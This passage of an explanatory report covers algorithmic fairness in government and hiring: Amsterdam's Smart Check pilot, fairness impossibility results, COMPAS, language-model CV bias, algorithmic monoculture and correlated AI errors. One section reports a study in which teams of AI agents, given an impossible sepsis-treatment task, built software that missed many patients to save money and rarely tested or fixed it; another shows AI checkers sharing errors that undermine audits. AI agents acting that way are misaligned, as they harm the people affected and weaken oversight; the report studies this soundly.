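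Random checks can find fewer errors than targeted ones. Suppose that 5% of claims contain an error, and that a profile as good as Rotterdam's raises the share found to 7.5%. A thousand targeted checks would find 75 errors and a thousand random ones only 50, so the agency would have to investigate 1,500 people at random to find 75. Most of the extra 500 would be honest. But everybody would be equally likely to be checked, and the agency would learn the true error rate in each group, which would break the feedback described above. Agencies also have little to lose by giving up profiling if they can't show that it is more effective, and the commission says they often can't.

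As a compromise, the agency could keep a profile but make a fixed share of its checks at random, so that it could at least find out whether the profile worked. This would not satisfy the commission, since the people the profile selected would still face most of the checks. Checking everyone does not guarantee fairness either. Robodebt applied the same formula to everyone, but the formula was wrong most often for people with irregular work.

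The government has not yet given a full answer. On the day the report came out, the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, urged public bodies to sign up for a test for discrimination risks in their own work (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Heerma roept overheden op tot discriminatietoets*). Two days later a member of parliament proposed a motion asking the government to carry out the commission's recommendations on profiling (Beckerman, 2026, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*). In July Heerma told parliament that preparations for a cabinet response would start that summer, but could not say when it would come or what form it would take (Ministerie van BZK, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*). The response was still being planned in October (Ministerie van BZK, 2026, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026*) and does not seem to have appeared by early December.

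In some of its other work, the ministry assumes that profiling will continue. It is looking into how to give the whole government access to a tool that tests whether an agency selects people from some groups more often than others, and plans to report on progress in early 2027. It is also drafting a bill to extend the Dutch equal treatment act to the government's own actions, and expects to publish a draft for consultation in the first half of 2027.

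## Can the bias be engineered out?

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. In 2019 the city began work on Smart Check, a model meant to pick out applications that deserved a closer look. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's investigations of applicants had found no wrongdoing. An investigation can delay payments to people who have almost no money, and investigators can demand bank records or visit applicants' homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems more often when it did, and avoid bias.

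Amsterdam hired consultants, asked academics and welfare recipients for advice, and tested the model repeatedly. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the city followed all the usual advice on "responsible AI" and that the system still failed.

### How Smart Check scored applicants

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns how risk changes with each fact and adds up the separate effects. An official can see how much an extra address raised somebody's score, which is much harder with a model like Rotterdam's, where 500 decision trees each combine several facts.

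Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, explains that one employee would check whether the flag made sense, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. City staff had judged more than half of these cases worthy of investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that "worthy of investigation" was partly a matter of opinion.

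### Four ways to measure the same bias

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model. "Blameless" here means staff saw no need for an investigation.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
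| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but against Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

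It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

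To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff judged that 40 of the first group and 60 of the second should be investigated. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups contain the equivalent of 50 such cases. Counting each of the other Western applicants as 0.83 and each of the other non-Western applicants as 1.25 keeps both groups' totals at 100. The model is then much less likely to treat facts that go with a non-Western nationality as signs of risk.

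In testing, this almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about this kind of problem. A model that is fair to migrants on average may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and each smaller group is harder to test.

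### The pilot in 2023

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that most of the biases had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also tended to flag these groups by mistake.

The model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. This was partly because it had learned from files in which more than half the people deserved investigation, so its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but that might not have corrected the reversed bias.

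The City of Amsterdam disagrees, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is better documented, because they published the counts behind it. But the city may be right that the bias test was inconclusive. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them overall. A gap of 22% would then mean 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one pilot in five. A longer pilot could have settled the question, but only by exposing more applicants to a model that might be discriminating against them.

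### What the clients' council objected to

The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that treating facts such as year of birth as signs of risk was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

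The developers removed age and some other variables, but carried on. This dealt with the one objection engineers could fix and left the other two largely unanswered. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have accepted the project because there was "too much emotion" about benefits. That may be true, but the council's point about proportionality would have applied even to an unbiased model.

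In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. De Koning had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's own test had found bias in their choices too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told Pulitzer Center that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process. By mid-2025 the city had postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare work several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

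### Why a test cannot be fair by every measure

More testing might have shown whether the reversed bias was real, but it could not have made all the measures in the first table equal. The table's figures imply that staff had judged about 60% of non-Dutch applications worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. When this share differs between two groups, a test cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates across them, except in special cases. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the error rates are the share of innocent people the test flags and the share of wrongdoers it misses.

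Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives this from a short formula. If a share *p* of a group are wrongdoers, the test catches a share *s* of them, and a share *v* of its flags are correct, then the share of innocent people it flags is

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

This rearranges the formula for the share of flagged benefit claimants who are cheats. If two groups have the same *v* and *s* but different *p*, their *f* must differ too. Suppose that in both groups half of all flags are correct and the test catches 60% of wrongdoers.

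| Per 1,000 people | Group where 10% offend | Group where 20% offend |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrongdoers caught | 60 | 120 |
| Innocent people | 900 | 800 |
| Innocent people flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 6.7% | 15% |

An innocent person in the second group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the first, even though flagged people in both groups are equally likely to be guilty.

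The agency could reduce the 15% to 6.7% by flagging fewer people in the second group. If half of its flags there were still correct, it would catch only 53 of the group's 200 wrongdoers, or 27%, compared with 60% in the first group. With better evidence about the second group, it might still catch 120 and wrongly flag only 53 people. But then 69% of flags in that group would be correct, compared with 50% in the first, and officials would have a reason to take flags in the second group more seriously.

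*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. It sets three requirements. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to be wrongdoers. The average score of innocent people, *x*, should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of wrongdoers, *y*.

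If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its share of wrongdoers, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. This rearranges to (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). If the groups have different values of *p*, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy this equation for both only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means that the scores predict perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can meet all three conditions even approximately only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have nearly the same *p*.

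The theorem applies to human judgement as well as software. It still allows tests to improve. If the test in the table were right in 90% of its flags and caught 90% of wrongdoers, it would flag 1.1% of innocent people in the first group and 2.5% in the second. The second figure is still more than twice the first, but the difference would harm far fewer people.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs came from a dispute over COMPAS, the risk score that a judge consulted before sentencing Eric Loomis. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

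| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Predictions of reoffending that were correct | 63% | 59% |
| Wrongly rated higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Wrongly rated low-risk, among those who did | 28% | 48% |

Based on the last two rows, ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who used the score, but that the score looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals.

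Both sides had described the score correctly. Given the different rates of reoffending, Northpointe could not have removed the imbalance in errors while keeping its ratings equally reliable. But the theorem doesn't justify the full imbalance. If COMPAS had caught 62% of reoffenders in each group and 61% of its predictions had been correct for both, then by the formula it would have wrongly rated about 42% of Black and 26% of white defendants who did not reoffend, which is a large gap but smaller than the real one.

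Chouldechova also shows how such a gap can affect sentences. If a higher-risk rating always added 12 months, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months longer than white defendants. Judges have discretion, so the real effect could be smaller or larger.

The figures have two weaknesses. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had assembled its data incorrectly, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changed the error rates at the centre of the dispute, but it did affect the share of predictions that were correct. The other weakness is that "reoffended" means police arrested the person again. If they arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true difference between the groups is smaller than the table suggests, and COMPAS is less reliable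 for Black defendants than it appears.

### Who should choose the measure

If no system can meet every standard, somebody has to decide which one matters most. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argues that this is a choice between competing values and that people should make it through political deliberation. A government that has to write its choice into software can at least state it publicly, while caseworkers make the same trade-off without stating it and probably without agreeing on it.

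The right choice depends partly on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a home visit, the innocent people it picks out are harmed, and there is a good case for equalising innocent people's chance of being flagged across groups. If it leads to extra help, the people it misses lose out. Equalising can also be unfair to individuals, because an agency may have to apply different thresholds to people with the same risk, which discrimination law may forbid.

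Amsterdam did explain its choice of measure, but its officials made the choice themselves. Elected councillors learned about the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city should have asked them rather than just informed them. The Participation Council's main question was whether to use such a model at all, and choosing between definitions of fairness assumes that the answer is yes.

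Even an openly chosen measure can't show that a system is lawful. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asked Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, to compare statistical fairness methods with legal tests for discrimination. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reports Weerts's finding that the methods can measure how many more men than women an algorithm selects, but not whether there is a good reason for the difference. Weerts also warns against just instructing a model to equalise a number. An employer could select equal numbers of men and women by picking the women at random, which would satisfy the rule but help hardly anyone. Weerts still thinks careful use of the methods should be possible in some cases, though the drawbacks may make it pointless.

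### Equally accurate models with less bias

Some biased models could be made fairer, despite the impossibility results. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. One model might wrongly refuse 70 minority applicants and 30 others, while another wrongly refuses 50 of each. If both approve the same number of good applicants, a lender has little reason to prefer the first. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that such alternatives are common enough for companies to have a duty to look for them.

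The makers of the American health-care software that predicted costs, for example, could remove most of the measured bias by predicting illness as well, without first settling any deep dispute about fairness. A developer who never looks for such an alternative can't claim that the bias was mathematically unavoidable.

Amsterdam did look for a fairer model. In tests, its reweighted model was more accurate than caseworkers and fairer by the city's measure, but neither advantage clearly held up in the pilot. Searching through many models makes such a result more likely, because the one that looks fairest may do so partly through luck in the test data. An agency therefore has to check its chosen model on new applicants, and again when the applicant population changes.

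### Is code easier to audit than a mind?

Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped prove the theorem about scores, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. An auditor can change one fact in a file and run the model again, as the journalists did with gender in Rotterdam. A caseworker who sees the same file twice may remember it, and may not know why they found the applicant suspicious.

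Amsterdam's experience partly supports this argument. The city could not legally give journalists its records on individual applicants, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. This let outsiders trace the bias through each version of the model. To compare the model with its caseworkers, the city also measured the caseworkers' biases, which agencies rarely do before they automate. But the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and the journalists had to trust the totals it sent them.

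Other agencies have been far less open. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how Sweden's benefits agency refused to disclose its model's code and inputs, or recent tests for discrimination. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. An outsider may learn more by observing an official who talks freely than by requesting secret government software.

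### Bias in language models

Smart Check added up the effects of 15 known facts. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a whole application and pick up hints of someone's sex or ethnicity that nobody thought to remove. Researchers often test for this by giving a model the same CV under different names.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five widely used models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. With a fixed cut-off for hiring, the differences would change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points. This effect is small for one applicant but adds up if employers screen millions of people this way. An auditor who compared only men with women, or only Black with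 white candidates, could have missed the disadvantage to Black men.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks used more realistic hiring tasks in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Telling models not to discriminate had seemed to remove bias in simple tests. When the researchers added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the best candidates, bias appeared despite such instructions. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, and the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could infer race from clues such as the college a candidate had attended, and their written reasoning gave no sign that this had affected the decision.

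The two studies disagree about Black men, so language models may not share one fixed prejudice. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, and the newer ones may behave differently. Test results also seem to depend on the wording of the task, which employers and agencies can change at any time.

Karvonen and Marks found a remedy that worked better than instructions. They located the patterns in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the model was making its decision. This usually cut the gap to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, with little loss of ability. The method requires access to the inside of the model, which the maker of a commercial system has but its customers usually don't.

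Swapping names can't find proxies, just as swapping genders couldn't in Rotterdam. A model could ignore every name and still mark down anyone with a five-year career gap. More women than men have such gaps from raising children, and an employer would need to know how well those applicants do the job before it could tell whether the penalty was fair. Swapping names also can't measure whether a model is wrong equally often about each group, because nobody knows how the imaginary candidates would have performed.

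## What happens when every institution relies on the same model?

If one employer's software marks down a job applicant unfairly, the applicant can apply elsewhere, but this helps only if the next employer judges them differently. Algorithmic monoculture weakens this protection, because the next employer may be using the same model. An AI authority is the extreme case, because a person who needs a pension or a passport can apply to only one state. Human governments are monopolies too, but their officials disagree with one another, so a claimant may do better with a different official, a tribunal or another agency. If one model made all of these decisions, a second application would usually get the same answer.

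### Ten employers and one ranking

Suppose ten employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they choose independently, each applicant has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of getting no interviews. If all ten use the same ranking, the same quarter of applicants gets every interview and the other 75% get none.

The systemic exclusion rate is the share of applicants whom every institution turns down. If *n* institutions each accept a share *p* of applicants independently, the rate is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. If they all use the same ranking and cut-off, the rate is 1 − *p*, however many institutions there are. Each institution accepts the same share *p* in both cases, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would see no difference.

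### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

A shared model can harm the people it misjudges, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that it may also fail to improve decisions overall, even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The evaluators make mistakes independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

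The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must on average be better than its runner-up. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however good the evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm exists that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their evaluators.

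For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm, and rankings that put more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely. The evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
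| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whichever method the other firm uses, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 it would have had if neither had adopted it. If the algorithm mistakenly ranks the best candidate last, both firms pass that person over, whereas a second evaluator might have spotted the mistake. The best candidate ends up without a job 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when both use evaluators.

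The loss here is less than half a percent, and the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also modest, including one of about 4%. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, both firms gain from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the losses in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is therefore weak evidence that monoculture does much damage, but it does show that a government can't decide whether every agency should use a model just by testing the model's accuracy in isolation.

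### Four million real job applications

The best evidence about real job applicants comes from pymetrics, which screened candidates for large employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022 for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. It then recommended applicants who played like the employees, on average about 58% of those who applied for a position. The researchers could not observe the final decisions, but they believe that employers rejected most of the other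 applicants without a person considering them.

Most of the models served a single employer, but 42 served more than one. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so different models used the same results for each applicant. One bad performance could therefore affect almost a year of applications.

Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many people would have received no recommendations if each position's rejection rate had stayed the same but the decisions had been independent. The actual number was higher, however many positions people had applied to. About 35,700 people applied to four positions, and 10% of them received no recommendations. With independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would be about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, compared with roughly one in 6,000 by the same calculation.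 This gap is proportionally larger, but the 4% represents only about 20 people.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of 939 applicants. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody would have been rejected everywhere. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to positions related to the ones they had chosen. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

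Some of these rejections may have been correct. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, and somebody who would do all ten jobs badly ought to get ten rejections. For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Those rejections clustered no more than chance would predict, which the researchers take as a sign that clustering may be distinctive of centralised screening. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the economists had deliberately made the applicants equally attractive, so there were no weak candidates for the firms to agree on rejecting.

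The records also show how pooling results can hide bias. Under an American rule of thumb, regulators may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate of the group selected most often. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

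### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Buying language models from different suppliers seems to help institutions avoid monoculture less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Some of this agreement is probably harmless, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others.

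Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. If this trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be common to all of them.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 real CVs against job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interviewed their top quarter. If 20 employers all used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model instead, the share was about 20%, still far above the 0.3% expected if they decided independently. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, because all the employers were filling the same kind of job.

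Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, examined which applicants this kind of agreement excludes. They tested one model from each of ten developers, in two versions: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the post-trained model, which has been trained further to be a useful assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented job applicants, while the researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted this applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

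The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained ones 17.3%. If each model had picked its favourite by coin toss, the figure would have been about 1%. Most of the increase seems to have come from the models agreeing on who was better qualified, because post-training made them give more weight to skills and experience. Employers would presumably welcome that, but it leaves less qualified applicants with no other employer to turn to.

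But the models also shared a bias against older people. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, and post-training had made the bias worse in eight of the ten model families. Earlier research found that discrimination against Black applicants varied widely between American employers, so a person turned down by a prejudiced firm could hope to find a fairer one. Applicants have less chance of doing so if ten developers' models share the same bias. The profiles in this experiment were much simpler than real CVs, and the models were all small enough to run on a single chip, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

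### When one employer's reject is another's hire

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan knew about the risk, having helped prove the theorem about the two firms.

Their main point is that the simple arithmetic of exclusion ignores the number of jobs. Suppose that 100 applicants compete for 50 jobs, five at each of ten employers. If all ten employers use the same ranking, they all want the same people first, but each person can take only one job. The first employer hires the top five, the second hires the next five, and so on until 50 people have jobs. If the employers use ten different rankings, an applicant rejected by one may be hired by another, but 50 people still end up without jobs.

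Monoculture does change which applicants get jobs. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) modelled a market with many employers, where an applicant needs only one of them to rate them highly enough. If employers judge independently and large errors are rare, nearly all the best applicants get such a rating and few others do. If all employers share a single score, a good applicant who is scored too low by chance loses every job to weaker applicants.

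But monoculture also has advantages for applicants. In Peng and Garg's model, anyone who gets an offer gets one from every employer, so everyone who is hired goes to their first choice. Monoculture also narrows the gap between people who can send dozens of applications and those who can't. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

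Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many. The pymetrics records only partly support this. Central records made the study possible, but the company's own pooled analysis had missed the problem.

They take more seriously the objection that monoculture wastes information. One answer is to average many evaluators' scores into a single ranking. In their simulations, this led to slightly better hiring than letting each firm use its own evaluator, and it removed much of the loss from monoculture. But they are unsure whether anyone would pay to collect so much information. They also worry that if a shared system always picks whoever looks best, people may never find out that it was wrong about everyone else, which is the selective labels problem on the scale of a whole society.

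These arguments apply to government only where places are limited, as with social housing or popular schools. Most benefits have no such limit. If a model wrongly refuses someone a disability pension, nobody else receives it instead, so every such mistake adds to the number of people excluded. If that model also assesses claims for parking permits and help at home, the same misjudgement could deny the person those too.

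Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm can profit by hiring good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. Competition doesn't help people who are refused a state pension, because no rival agency would profit by granting them one.

### Can one AI check another?

A government that used AI to make decisions would probably use AI to check them too, because paying people to read every file would cost too much. As with the two human checks described earlier, a second model helps only to the extent that it catches errors that the first one misses.

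In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much AI checkers differ from one another. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

If *k* models vote and the average correlation between two models' errors is *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

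*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When the errors of *k* models have a correlation of *r*, the models are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent votes. This equals *k* when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 2.6 here.

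All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for nine independent voters of the same quality. An official who treated a unanimous verdict as proof would be wrong about once in every 11 cases. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, so the other eight models added almost nothing to accuracy. On another set of sentences, the best model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote. Giving some models' votes more weight recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

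People also share errors, but less than the models do. By the same measure, Kohli's human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Many of the sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so some of the models' "errors" were just minority readings. But the nine models scored no higher, at 2.0 votes, in a separate test where they picked the better of two answers.

Shared errors can also make an audit misleading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An agency that audited its benefits model this way might get a reassuring score that partly reflected mistakes the two models shared. To find those mistakes, it would need evidence that neither model had produced, such as telephone interviews with a random sample of claimants or payslips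 from their employers.

### Who is responsible in a team of AI agents?

An AI authority might consist of many agents, each doing part of the work. Such a team can fail even when each agent would have behaved well alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model.

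In one task, the agents had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers had deliberately made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and even if the software treated only the 27 needed to reach 95%, the average cost across the group would be $1,445 per patient.

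The teams tended to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing a model alone would not have predicted how a team of its copies would behave, and testing on one task would not have predicted behavior on the other.

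Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. Across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. These three behaviours explained 84% of that difference, and accounting for them reduced it to about 4 points. The explanation worked much less well for the news task. The finding also depends on the accuracy of another Claude model, which the researchers used to label the agents' behaviour.

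The researchers had agents review each other's work, gave them a group chat and told every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, but none of these obvious remedies worked reliably. The most effective remedy was to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the software, and to have the manager write a document setting out what a safe system had to achieve. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level with all five models.

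The experiment covered only Claude models, and it treated the single agent's choice between lives and money as the right one. But a benefits agency could easily fail in the same way. One agent might calculate a claimant's income, another apply the rules and a third write the letter, each correctly, without any of them checking whether the family could still pay its rent. A safety lead could be assigned to check this. In the experiment, though, the lead ran on the same model as the rest of the team, so it could deal with problems the others had neglected but would probably miss any the model could not detect.

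## Do people say less when a machine is judging them?

The chilling effect, or silence out of fear, is unusually hard to measure. A wrongful refusal leaves a file that somebody can reopen, but there is no record when a student decides not to post a political comment. The effect can also occur when the system makes no mistakes, because people respond to what they expect it to do.

### Why people stay well inside the line

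Suppose a foreign student values posting a lawful comment about a war at $10 and keeping their visa at $50,000. Posting makes sense only if the chance of losing the visa is below 1 in 5,000. The rules are vague, so the student thinks there is a 1% chance that an official who read the comment would object to it. If officials read one comment in 1,000, the risk is 1 in 100,000, and the student posts. But if software reads every comment and is just as likely to object, the risk rises to 1 in 100, and the student keeps quiet.

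In general, a person speaks if *b* is greater than *m* × *v* × *L*, where *b* is what speaking is worth to them, *m* is the chance that the authority sees the comment, *v* is the chance that it treats a lawful comment as a violation, and *L* is the loss if it does. Cheap monitoring raises *m*, and vague rules raise *v*. Software one-tenth as likely as the official to object would still leave a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is too high for this student. Other people might have learned from the comment, but the student would bear the whole penalty and has little reason to count that benefit.

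Monitoring has become cheap. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that widely available language models can classify text, detect its sentiment and map social networks, all of which state surveillance systems already do. Reading everyone's posts once required a huge number of clerks, so most people could assume that nobody was reading theirs.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) builds a fuller mathematical model, in which people decide how much dissent to show based on how closely an authority watches, how much it tolerates and how severely it punishes. If surveillance is perfect, only the bold speak out and everyone else censors themselves, regardless of how strongly they disagree. The model also predicts more self-censorship in Russia than in China, other things being equal, because Russia's newest filtering system monitors traffic more deeply.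 But this is only a prediction, and the two countries differ in other ways.

### How to measure silence

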